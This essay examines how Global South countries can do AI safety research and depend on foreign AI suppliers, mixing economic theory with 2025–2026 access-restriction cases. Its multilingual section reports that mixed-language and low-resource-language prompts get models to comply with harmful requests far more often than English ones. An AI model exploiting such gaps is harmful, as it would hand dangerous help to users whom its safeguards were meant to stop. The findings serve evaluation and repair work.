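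A group could do nearly all of this by querying existing models and talking to the people who use them. None of the projects requires a frontier model's weights or access to it before release. Choosing such projects makes sense for organisations with little money, because distant laboratories do this work badly. But it leaves the study of new and dangerous abilities to companies and the better-equipped institutes.

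The procurement project may have the most influence over companies, because a health ministry can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier opens its files, which a research group cannot compel it to do. Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant, a technology services company, complained at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Losing a government contract would be a penalty, at least where the government has another supplier available.

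The network may come to depend on the companies whose products it tests. Microsoft was among the firms that offered investment in infrastructure and shared data. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras raised a different worry, that several AI safety networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the United Nations. He asked them to coordinate and to concentrate on problems that need work across borders. Otherwise, three networks could each ask the same few speakers of a small language to grade the same model's answers.

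### Whether results in English hold in other languages

Where researchers work matters for safety only if it changes what they find. Shrestha and colleagues concede that their data don't directly show that fairness methods from a few countries fail elsewhere. Testing the same request in several languages gives better evidence, because only the language changes.

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* summarises four studies by its own authors, who work mainly in India. In one, they tested open-weight models with 3,150 harmful or borderline translated prompts across ten languages. English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese have plenty of digital text; Arabic, Korean and Thai have less; and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese have the least. The models gave unsafe answers far more often in the languages with little text.

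Mixing languages in a sentence, such as Hindi and English, had a larger effect. The models complied with about 9% of harmful requests in English and about 69% when the requests mixed languages. In some Hindi and Arabic cases the rate passed 90%. The researchers found the same weakness in mixed-language messages written by real users, so it isn't limited to artificial prompts.

This seems to happen because models pay less attention to words that signal danger when the surrounding language changes. A repair that restored this attention recovered about 80% of the lost safety. That would lower the rate from 69% to roughly 21%, still more than twice the English rate of 9%.

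Corrections of factual errors can fail to carry over from one language to another. Developers can change a single fact inside a model without retraining it. When researchers made such changes in English and checked them in eight languages, the changes often had no effect in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. If a developer corrected a dangerous medical error after a complaint in English, a hospital in Chennai would have to test the correction again in Tamil.

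The fourth study relied on local annotators as well as translation. It covered 11 cultures and 11 subjects, including religion, migration and corruption. Models that passed standard tests for toxic language still gave answers that the annotators judged insensitive or harmful. Training the models further on the annotators' preferences greatly reduced such answers without making the models less useful. Disagreement among annotators complicates this approach, since people within one culture don't all take offence at the same things.

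This evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that safety in English carries over to other languages, but it is a weaker guide to the size of the gap today. It comes from researchers summarising their own work, and the tests used open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, which newer models have overtaken. The safety institutes' joint exercise, an independent check, also found problems in Kiswahili, but its results don't confirm a gap of 60 points.

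A laboratory in California could run most of these tests if it hired speakers of the languages, but it would have more difficulty knowing which tests to run. Chenai Chair suggested in New Delhi that a farming app with a male voice could increase the risk of violence against women in places with high gender inequality. She offered this as a possibility, not a research finding, but a tester who checks only the accuracy of the farming advice would never look for it. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft described the company's problem as how to keep up careful, community-led evaluation across thousands of languages. Local researchers can start with the language spoken at their nearest clinic without waiting for companies, which will probably start with the languages of their largest markets.

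### An audit of a child-welfare system

Language tests also don't show what an institution does with a model's output. That requires an audit, and audits are rare in the Global South. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments over ten years, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sectors of Latin America alone. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Their organisation, Eticas, conducts such audits and would benefit if funders followed their recommendation to require more of them. Still, if they overlooked a published audit, others could easily show this by pointing to it.

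Eticas audited a national child-welfare system in Latin America in 2019 and 2020. The system used 280 variables from seven government sources, covering 3.9 million children, and gave local offices a monthly list of children to prioritise. Its model predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separates children from their families, but officials described the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. Eticas tested five possible targets and found that the system used programme entry because the model could predict it best.

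Many abused children never enter such a programme. A court may decide against it, the programme may have no room, or the case may never reach the agency. The system therefore directed social workers to children who resembled past cases, and could miss children whom the state had always overlooked.

The headline measure of accuracy was also misleading. The model scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, which means that, given one child who was later separated and one who was not, it ranks the first as riskier 94% of the time. But social workers see only the children the model ranks in the riskiest 5%, and that group included 73% of the children who were later separated.

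About 3 in every 1,000 children were separated. The system would flag about 50 of those 1,000, including roughly two of the three who were later separated. Some of the other 48 may have needed help too. A social worker who heard only the 94% figure could easily trust the list too much and ignore a child who wasn't on it.

Finding other faults required knowledge of the country's records. Migrant children often lacked a national identification number, so the data probably covered them poorly. The model gave citizens high-risk scores 1.62 times as often as foreigners. Indigenous children received higher scores than others even though the designers had removed indigenous status from the data. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the designers had left them out of both training and testing.

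Eticas is a Spanish organisation, so this case shows that foreign auditors can also find such problems. The international institution that had funded the system asked for the audit and secured broad access to the data. That access probably mattered more than the auditors' nationality. Neither that institution nor the ministry published the report after Eticas delivered it in March 2020, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone acted on it.

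Foreign suppliers are not to blame for that silence, or for Amnesty International's failure to get access when it tried to audit a system that combines residents' records in the Indian state of Telangana. Governments in the Global South also decide how much to spend on scrutiny. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, of which less than half a percent, at most about $21 million, goes to oversight and governance. Brookings similarly found that AI funding in Africa goes mainly to uses in health, farming and education. Having more chips would not by itself change how this money is divided in Brazil or Africa.

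### What open-weight models make possible

One reply is that researchers no longer need anyone's permission, because they can download a capable model and study it themselves. The language studies support much of this. Researchers working mainly in India used open-weight models to find the failures and repair some of them. One repair, which would be impossible through a closed model's chat window, adjusted about 3% of a model's parameters, chosen separately for each language, and improved safety in all ten languages.

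The hardware for such work can be modest. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits easily on one A100. A researcher who can afford even two hours a day on that chip could run many tests on a small model. The researcher can also keep the same version for years so that someone else can repeat the experiment, whereas the owner of a closed model may change or withdraw it.

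Size is a more serious limit, because the strongest open-weight models need many GPUs at once. An unreliable power supply also makes them harder to run locally. Brookings cites an average of 87 blackouts a year in sub-Saharan Africa, against one in North America. A university can rent GPUs abroad, but then it depends on a cloud company instead of a model's owner. A cloud company is at least easier to replace, if several are willing to serve the university.

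Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. That delay hardly matters for much local research. A hospital may use the same model for longer than that, so a fault in its Bengali answers is still worth finding after the delay. The delay matters more for research on dangerous abilities, because the newest closed models are likely to show them first. By the time an open-weight model has the same ability, the public may already have been using the closed one for months.

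A result from an open-weight model may also not apply to a commercial product. Companies add filters and hidden instructions to their models, which can block unsafe answers or introduce new faults. Researchers can check for some of these differences by sending the same questions to the commercial product. They would usually need the company's help to learn why the answers differ, to see its usage logs or full training data, or to test a model before release.

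Getting that help can be difficult. In the Brookings essay, Sienka Dounia, an African researcher who works on AI alignment, says that requests for access to models met with scepticism. This is one person's experience, and the reason may have been an unfamiliar institution, a weak proposal or prejudice. But a grant for GPUs would not remove this barrier. The essay also points out that developers alone decide what to share, and that OpenAI and the French company Mistral both became less open after promising openness. Researchers could no longer count on being able to study the next model in the same way.

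Brookings suggests that African researchers offer companies something they lack, such as skilled teams who can test models in African languages, in return for access. This could work with a company that wants customers in Lagos or Nairobi, because it needs those tests for its product to sell. It would work less well for a language whose speakers have little money to spend. A team that relies on a company's goodwill for its next project also has a reason to judge the current model leniently. Researchers with an open-weight model and their own funding don't have that problem, which is a good reason to keep some of the work independent even when a company offers better access.

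## Theory: when relying on a foreign supplier is reasonable

A country can benefit from AI safety research without doing any of it. If a laboratory in London publishes a method for making chatbots refuse dangerous requests, a hospital in Lusaka can use it for free without limiting anyone else's use. That is the best argument for relying on others. The arguments against come mostly from older work on trade, industry and sanctions, and concern what suppliers can do once others need them.

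### Safety findings as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others (it is non-rivalrous) and nobody can keep others from using it (it is non-excludable). A stable climate meets both conditions, while oil meets neither because burning it uses it up and its owner can refuse to sell it.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) finds that the knowledge safety research produces is often a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. A company may keep a new technique to itself for a while, but techniques tend to spread, partly because researchers in this field usually post their papers online for free. Compute, funding and specialised talent are not public goods. A chip that is busy with one experiment cannot run another, and its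 owner can turn a customer away. Access to a closed model doesn't qualify either, because the owner can refuse a researcher even when that researcher's queries would take little from anyone else.

Published findings are therefore the safest thing to depend on, since nobody can take back a paper that thousands of people have downloaded. But someone has to decide to publish them, and Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes models more capable, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep it secret. A finding can also be hard to use even when it is free to read. A method for repairing a model's answers in Hausa helps Nigerians only if the developer applies it or a local team has the model's weights and the skill to apply it. And other people's research covers only the questions they chose to study.

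If every country waits for another to pay, too little research gets done. The harm from this free-riding depends on how countries' contributions combine. Sometimes only the most successful effort counts, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "single best-shot" case. Their examples include formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as intended. Once one team has a method that works, everyone can use it. Malawi would add almost nothing by funding a small rival team, so it can reasonably leave the funding to richer countries.

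In the "weakest-link" case, everyone's safety depends on the least careful place, much as an outbreak in a country with poor disease surveillance can spread to others. No country can leave safety work entirely to others, because careful testing in California does not make an unsafe developer elsewhere any safer. This gives richer countries a selfish reason to pay for basic safety work in poorer ones. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome* (2023) suggested that companies might one day have to train advanced models in countries such as India, whose data they need and whose laws might require local training. But most of the largest AI clusters are in the United States and China, so for now a careless frontier developer is more likely to be there.

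Much of the work that poorer countries are best at fits neither case, because each contribution adds to the total. A Kiswahili test doesn't replace a Bengali one, and nobody else is likely to write the Bengali one soon. So free-riding is a poor strategy for local-language testing, even where it is a good one for mathematics.

Some critics object to the idea of a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues cite postcolonial writers on climate policy, who argue that the term can make everyone equally responsible for a problem that a few countries created. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". An AI treaty that imposed the same testing costs on a start-up in Nairobi as on Google would face the same objection.

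### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic warning about unequal trade in his 1945 book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. Eichengreen, an economic historian, wrote in 2026 that the book was largely ignored at first but now shapes how people think about trade. Its central idea is the "influence effect", in which a powerful state can arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. Even if the state never interrupts trade, its partners know what they would lose and may change their policies to avoid the risk.

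Renting AI compute from abroad can make a country depend on its supplier far more than the supplier depends on it. For example, if a small country's universities rent all their GPUs from one American company, losing the contract could halt their research, while the company would lose little revenue. The country's government might therefore hesitate to fine the company or vote against the United States at the United Nations.

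Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours, and later archival work weakened part of it. *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small* (Ritschl 2001) used German records of foreign exchange balances from 1938 to 1940 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. South-eastern Europe had come to depend on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed. Massive exploitation generally began with military occupation. But these records measure economic exploitation, and a state can gain political influence from trade without profiting from it.

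Hirschman also came to think the theory was incomplete. In *Beyond asymmetry*, he argued that a weaker country may want its freedom more than the stronger one wants to dominate it (Hirschman, 1978). The weaker country can also concentrate its diplomats on one or two relationships, while a great power must deal with the whole world. Kenya, for example, can probably give its relations with American AI companies more thought than Washington gives to Kenya. But a great power's inattention can also harm a small country, which may lose access under a rule that officials wrote with China in mind.

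### Dependency theory

Hirschman was mainly concerned with what one state can make another do. Latin American scholars in the 1960s and 1970s asked more broadly who decides how a poorer economy develops. Cardoso and Faletto (1979), in *Dependency and development in Latin America*, a translation of a 1969 book, describe an extreme form of dependence in which the growth and interests of richer economies determine what a country produces and consumes. Industrialising does not necessarily end dependence. Argentina and Brazil had begun to make their own capital goods, such as machinery, but foreigners still controlled much of their industry.

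Cardoso, who later became president of Brazil, developed the point in a 1972 article, also called *Dependency and Development in Latin America*. According to older theories of imperialism, foreign companies would extract raw materials and keep poor countries from industrialising. By the 1960s this no longer described the largest Latin American economies. Manufacturing's share of American direct investment in Brazil rose from 24% in 1929 to 69% in 1968, and in Mexico from 1% to 68%. Volkswagen and General Electric wanted to sell to Latin Americans, so they needed at least some of them to prosper. Cardoso concluded that "dependency, monopoly capitalism and development are not contradictory terms". The countries remained dependent because the technology for making the machines stayed abroad, mostly in the United States.

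On this theory, more data centres, more AI users and a growing software industry would not show that a country had become less dependent. Nairobi could have all three while companies in California decided which languages to test and which harms to count. Cardoso and Faletto also stress that foreign economic power works partly through local groups that gain from it. A ministry that receives free model credits, or a local company that resells cloud services, may welcome an arrangement that independent researchers dislike, so a government's acceptance is weak evidence of what the rest of the country thinks.

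Dependency theory is hard to test. If a poor country stagnates, dependence can explain it, and if the country grows, Cardoso can call this dependent development. Hirschman's criticism applies too, since dependency writers paid little attention to how weaker countries push back. Readers may be partly at fault. In *The Consumption of Dependency Theory in the United States*, Cardoso complained that studies of particular Latin American histories had become a general paradigm abroad. Cardoso and Faletto listed countries that had gained some autonomy without growing rich, including China and Cuba. China now supplies AI models to much of the world and Cuba does not, so autonomy alone evidently isn't enough to make a country a supplier.

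### Hold-up

Hold-up can occur between any two firms, even when no empire or great power is involved. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) describes how it happens. Once one party has made an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, the other can demand better terms, up to roughly what the first would lose by leaving.

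Suppose a laboratory pays a cloud company $2 million for computing time and spends another $500,000 adapting its software to that company's chips. A rival offers the same computing time for $2 million, but the laboratory would have to spend $500,000 again to adapt its software to the rival's chips. Its current supplier can now raise the price to almost $2.5 million before the laboratory would save money by switching. A laboratory that foresees this may refuse the original offer, even though $2 million was a fair price.

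Suppliers have an interest in making it expensive for customers to leave. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* describes how AI exporters can sell chips, data centres and models as a bundle that is hard to replace piece by piece. Leicht notes that this conflicts with many importing countries' desire for a reliable supply that gives foreigners no leverage over them.

Ownership is one protection against hold-up, and the abstract of the 1978 paper also mentions contracts and joint ownership. In a well-known example from the car industry, Fisher Body had to buy stamping machines and dies that were useful only for making General Motors bodies. In 1919 the two companies signed a long-term exclusive contract, which Klein explains in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* as a way to prevent hold-up without a merger. A group of African universities could similarly ask for a ten-year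 price guarantee before adapting its software to one company's chips.

Ronald Coase, whose 1937 work on why firms exist underlies this literature, rejected the hold-up argument, as *The why or why not of vertical* (Antidismal blog, 2013) notes. He thought a company would usually deal fairly because cheating one customer would put off others. Grossman and Hart's 1986 theory of ownership, by contrast, assumes that no contract can cover every eventuality, so some room for hold-up always remains.

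Coase's point about reputation applies to some extent to cloud companies, which have thousands of customers to lose. It applies less when the customer is a small university whose complaint nobody hears. Neither reputation nor a contract protects a buyer if the supplier's government forbids the sale, because the company then has to cut the customer off even if it wants to keep it.

### Control of network hubs

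*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) starts from the observation that large networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. Most international bank transfers, for example, rely on one messaging system. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

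A state with the hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare two networks to show this. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies can watch other countries and cut them off, as long as they agree. On the internet, the United States can make companies hand over information but lacks the domestic institutions to cut other countries off. American power is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

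AI seems closer to finance. American law can make a closed model's owner hand over its usage logs, and export controls let Washington exclude foreign users. Washington can also act informally, as its requests to withhold new models from Britain's institute show. Only a downloaded open-weight model avoids both disclosure and exclusion.

By contrast, in Farrell and Newman's summary, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected global networks to have several possible hubs, and gaps between the strong and the weak to tend to shrink as new connections form. Coercion can also speed up this narrowing. Farrell and Newman wrote in *Introducing a New Paper on Weaponized Interdependence* that China and Russia were already thinking more systematically about how to resist economic pressure and apply their own.

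Keohane and Nye's prediction holds better for AI models than for chips or frontier training. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts the 2026 cost of reproducing a large 2023 model at under ten million dollars, against tens of millions for the original, so a determined state can build an older model. But the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and at that rate a single large run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* argues that AI infrastructure tends towards natural monopoly because fixed costs are this high and serving each extra user costs little. Researchers can therefore choose among several suppliers if they want to study a good model, but they have hardly any choice if they need thousands of new chips.

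### An invented example

These theories describe how a supplier could cause harm, but not how likely the harm is or how much a buyer should pay to avoid it. The following example uses invented figures to show how a buyer might decide.

A research institute needs a computing cluster for a project. Owning one would cost $6 million and renting the same capacity would cost $2 million. Owning costs more mainly because the institute's machines would often stand idle, while a cloud company can rent idle machines to someone else. If the supplier cuts the institute off, the institute loses work worth $20 million. Call the chance of a cut-off during the project *p*. The average cost of renting is then $2 million plus *p* times $20 million, and renting is cheaper when

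2 + 20*p* < 6, or *p* < (6 − 2) ÷ 20 = 20%.

The institute has to estimate *p*. It starts with a rough guess of 10%, expressed as a Beta(1,9) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The distribution's two numbers work like counts of imaginary past cases, here one with a cut-off and nine without. The institute then adds real cases to these counts, and its new estimate is the number of cut-offs divided by the total.

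Suppose that ten similar institutes have rented from foreign suppliers and two lost access. Adding these two cut-offs and eight uneventful cases gives 3 out of 20, or 15%. That is below 20%, so the institute should rent. But people may remember the two cut-offs and forget the eight uneventful contracts. In that case the institute adds only the cut-offs and gets 3 out of 12, or 25%, so it buys the cluster.

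| What the institute counts | Cut-offs ÷ all cases | Estimate of *p* | Average cost of renting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its initial guess only | 1 ÷ 10 | 10% | $4 million | Rent |
| The guess and all ten real cases | 3 ÷ 20 | 15% | $5 million | Rent |
| The guess and the two cut-offs | 3 ÷ 12 | 25% | $7 million | Own |

The institute with the selective memory pays $6 million to avoid renting, which would cost $5 million on average once the risk of a cut-off is included. The mistake is in its list of past cases, not in its arithmetic or any grudge against the supplier. Such lists tend to include cut-offs because newspapers report them, while nobody reports a contract that was renewed on time.

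Selective memory matters less to someone with more experience. If the initial 10% estimate were based on a hundred cases instead of ten, the full record would raise it to about 11%, and remembering only the two cut-offs would raise it to about 12%, so the institute would rent either way. A government buying AI services for the first time lacks that experience.

However, it is sometimes reasonable to ignore the eight uneventful cases. If all eight institutes were in countries allied with the supplier's government, their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to an institute in Zimbabwe. People who agree on every fact in the record can still disagree about which cases are comparable. Much of the argument over whether history justifies distrust is probably about that.

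The example also shows how history and cost can enter the same calculation. An institute that refuses to rent because it remembers past cut-offs should change its mind when it sees the full record, or when the rent falls far enough. If it still refuses when it believes the risk is only 5%, it must have another reason, such as dignity, domestic politics or a principled objection to foreign control.

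Among other simplifications, the example assumes that nobody can cut off an owned cluster, although the owner may need foreign spare parts, software updates and replacement chips. If ownership carried a 5% chance of the same $20 million loss, owning would cost $7 million on average, and the threshold for renting would rise from 20% to 25%. Even the institute with the selective memory would then have no financial reason to prefer owning.

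It also leaves out options between owning and relying on one supplier. Suppose the institute could keep a second supplier ready for an extra $1 million, reducing the loss from a cut-off to $8 million. This would cost $4.2 million on average at a 15% risk and $5 million at 25%, making it the cheapest choice in both cases. A second supplier helps only if the same government cannot cut off both.

Other omissions favour owning or make the answer less certain. An institute that could not survive a $20 million loss should pay extra to avoid it, so its threshold would be below 20%. The loss is also hard to estimate. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) models what severed trade links would cost eighty economies, using data on fifty industries, but an industry average cannot show what one laboratory would lose. Owning also uses local resources. According to *The Environmental Cost of Digital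 Sovereignty*, one cluster of 1,024 GPUs in the United Arab Emirates uses 34.3 million litres of water a year, in a country that has very little. The institute can buy chips but not a frontier model, so ownership isn't an option for research on closed models.

### When buyers distrust the host

Rich buyers can also distrust poorer host countries. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper from July, asks whether developing countries with cheap electricity could sell computing power abroad. In the paper's trade model of 85 countries, a buyer compares the cost of production in each country, then adds a cost for network delay and, if it distrusts the host country, a "sovereignty premium".

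Cheap power is a small advantage. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of computing and sells for similar prices everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries. A buyer who would pay 20% more for a country it trusts will turn down a host it distrusts, even if that host is 15% cheaper than its rivals. In the model, distrust among buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, eliminates nearly all of the developing countries' potential exports. The Carnegie Endowment similarly found that local costs matter little. Even if electricity prices doubled, an American data centre would lose less money than if it opened a year late.

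Borrowing costs add to the problem. Lokshin estimates that a local operator who pays ten percentage points more for capital than a large Western cloud company spends an extra $0.29 per GPU-hour. That is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

The model cannot show how much distrust exists. It treats distrust as an added cost, which builds in some loss of exports, and its main contribution is to show how little distrust is needed to cause that loss. Several other inputs are rough. The reproducibility package for *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* shows that Lokshin estimated each country's data-centre capacity and graded the reliability of its grid partly by personal judgement. Investment patterns fit the model but also have other explanations. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer but has only 5 megawatts of data centres, while Malaysia,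 India and Brazil attract far more investment despite higher costs. India and Brazil also have many customers at home, which Kyrgyzstan lacks.

Still, the result matters for a country that wants its own cluster in case a foreign supplier cuts it off. Selling spare capacity abroad would keep the machines in use and lower the cost of each hour of local research computing. If foreign buyers distrust the host and don't buy, that capacity sits idle and the country pays more for the computing its own researchers do.

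## Recorded cases of AI access being cut off or restricted

Research institutes have few real cases from which to estimate their risk of losing a foreign supplier, and most date from 2026. In some, users lost a service they already had. In others, people had to wait for a new model. In December 2026, two companies withheld a discovery instead of a product.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

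In January 2025, days before Donald Trump took office, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule to ration advanced AI chips worldwide. Trusted allies would have had streamlined access, countries of concern would have faced strict denials, and all others would have had quotas (Gupta and Reddie 2026, *The LLM Mirage*).

The top tier contained the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan and Germany, but no Global South country. Most of the Global South, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, was in the middle tier, alongside Switzerland, Poland and Israel. A few poorer countries under American arms embargoes, such as Haiti, Sudan and Zimbabwe, were in the bottom tier with China and Russia.

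A middle-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027, though companies with special approval could bring in more. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer didn't count towards the cap. The national model costed in the study of Brazil and Mexico needs about 350 H100s, so a group of universities could have bought enough for it without using up any of its country's cap. The cap would mainly have limited commercial data centres, but that could still have affected researchers who rent from them.

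The quotas were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it called burdensome for industry and damaging to diplomatic relations. No one was denied chips under the quotas. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the administration's position as a policy of non-enforcement, which a government can reverse more easily than a repeal.

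Older controls remained after the withdrawal. The Commerce Department had restricted sales of the best chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, including Pakistan, Vietnam and Egypt but not India, Brazil, Kenya or Nigeria. In December 2025 the administration loosened the rules for China, letting approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, under a revenue-sharing arrangement.

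Gupta and Reddie argue that the rules keep changing because Washington never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so the limits became subject to commercial bargaining. They also describe the effect of such controls on the Global South as "enforced technological underdevelopment". This episode is weak evidence for that, since the quotas never applied and the exemption for small orders was generous. It better supports their point about instability, because someone planning a large data centre in Nairobi faced no quota in December 2024, the prospect of one in January 2025 and none again in May, and such a project takes much longer than that to plan and build.

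### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, from its email, Teams accounts and stored data. The European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara, which is about 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, on 18 July, and Microsoft suspended the services a few days later. India doesn't apply EU sanctions and Microsoft is an American company, but Microsoft also does business in Europe. Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian company, for email and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services within about two days.

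The services Nayara lost were office services, not AI, but Microsoft also runs one of the world's largest AI clouds. Its customers have to consider American law and the laws of every other place where it does business. Nayara's case is a poor guide to the risk for universities, because Nayara is partly owned by a Russian oil company and few universities are. The lawsuit may have sped up the return of the services, but a customer in a country where Microsoft earns little could not count on the same result.

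### Who could use Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company let 12 named partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations use the model to search their own code for flaws. No Indian bank, government agency or telecom operator was among them, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026).

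Indian companies asked for access within days. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) named three payment firms that wanted to test their own systems with the model. Manikandan and Gopakumar reported that the operator of India's national payment networks also sought early access, and that the central bank consulted its American and British counterparts. On 26 April India's cybersecurity agency told organisations to install critical fixes within 24 hours and to assume that attackers could exploit any newly disclosed flaw within hours.

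By late May, the Indian companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their own software for flaws that Mythos might find, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). The Indian government also wanted Anthropic to host its models in India because officials objected to running banking and telecom systems on infrastructure abroad, as Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026) reported.

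On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It did not name them, but India was the only Global South country on a Financial Times list cited in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*. India's government also barred banks from using Mythos over security fears, according to Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears*. An Indian bank could therefore have lacked access because of a decision by either Anthropic or its own government.

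Rich countries also had trouble getting access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that in mid-April Anthropic expected British banks to have the model within a week. At the end of May the governor of the Bank of England said they still hadn't worked out access, according to GARP (2026), a professional body for risk managers. Payment Expert (2026) reported that banks in the European Union had the same complaint and that OpenAI wrote to the European Commission offering help. Being left out of the first group was therefore normal almost everywhere, though most of the firms in that group were American.

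Organisations outside the programme still benefited in part. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). When they fix a flaw in Linux or a web browser, a bank in Accra can install the fix with its next update. Software that only one country uses does not benefit in this way. India's Unified Payments Interface handles over 18 billion transactions a month. Kazim Rizvi of The Dialogue, an Indian think tank, told ThePrint that a model like Mythos could combine several mediocre flaws across India's identity and financial systems into a serious attack. He called India's exclusion "a security and sovereignty concern".

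Smaller lenders may be worse off than India's large banks, which can at least turn to Infosys. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026) says it is unclear whether the new protections would ever reach microfinance lenders and mobile-money operators in developing countries. It describes a ransomware attack in July 2024 on one technology provider in India, which disrupted payments at nearly 300 small banks. The International Monetary Fund also warned in May that attackers might target developing countries because their defences are weaker, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026).

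### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, a Commerce Department letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

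The Commerce Department cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use such grounds against every foreigner. The department had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access.

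This may matter more to researchers abroad than the loss of the two models. Export controls had dealt mainly with chips, software and technical information, and had not seemed to cover someone in Lagos sending questions to an American model over the internet. Farrell and Newman argued that a state needs suitable legal institutions before it can shut foreigners out of a network, and in June the Commerce Department acted as if it had them for AI models. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority, and a court may yet agree.

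Foreign users also had no published rule to consult. The government had not released the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted, and Anthropic complained that it gave no specific details of the security concern. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the head of the US export-control agency told a congressional committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and didn't need to. Buyers can plan around a known rule, for example by staying below a quota, but planning is much harder when a letter could arrive at any time.

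The immediate damage to research was probably small. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that all its other models stayed available, and few studies can have depended on a three-day-old model. A team measuring how Fable answered medical questions in Hausa would have lost nineteen days but could have kept working on an older model. The loss was more serious for cybersecurity defenders who needed the newest abilities. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access, while some early testers of Mythos Preview, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept theirs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

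The return of access favoured Americans more clearly than the shutdown had. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then some customers had begun to look for other suppliers. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, an article in Risk.net, describes foreign banks adding suppliers because they feared another sudden withdrawal, although rising costs also played a part.

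### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI restricted access to its new GPT-5.6 models without being ordered to. On 26 June it offered them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the US government, and said the government had asked for this restriction. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cites a report that officials would approve customers case by case, so that intelligence agencies could identify threats before hostile governments got the models. A White House official denied this, telling Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that companies needed no permission and decided for themselves when to release a model.

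The general release came on 9 July, after thirteen days. Nobody lost an existing service, and OpenAI's older models remained on sale. For most researchers abroad this was an ordinary wait for a new product, except that Washington had influenced its length. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including "global partners".

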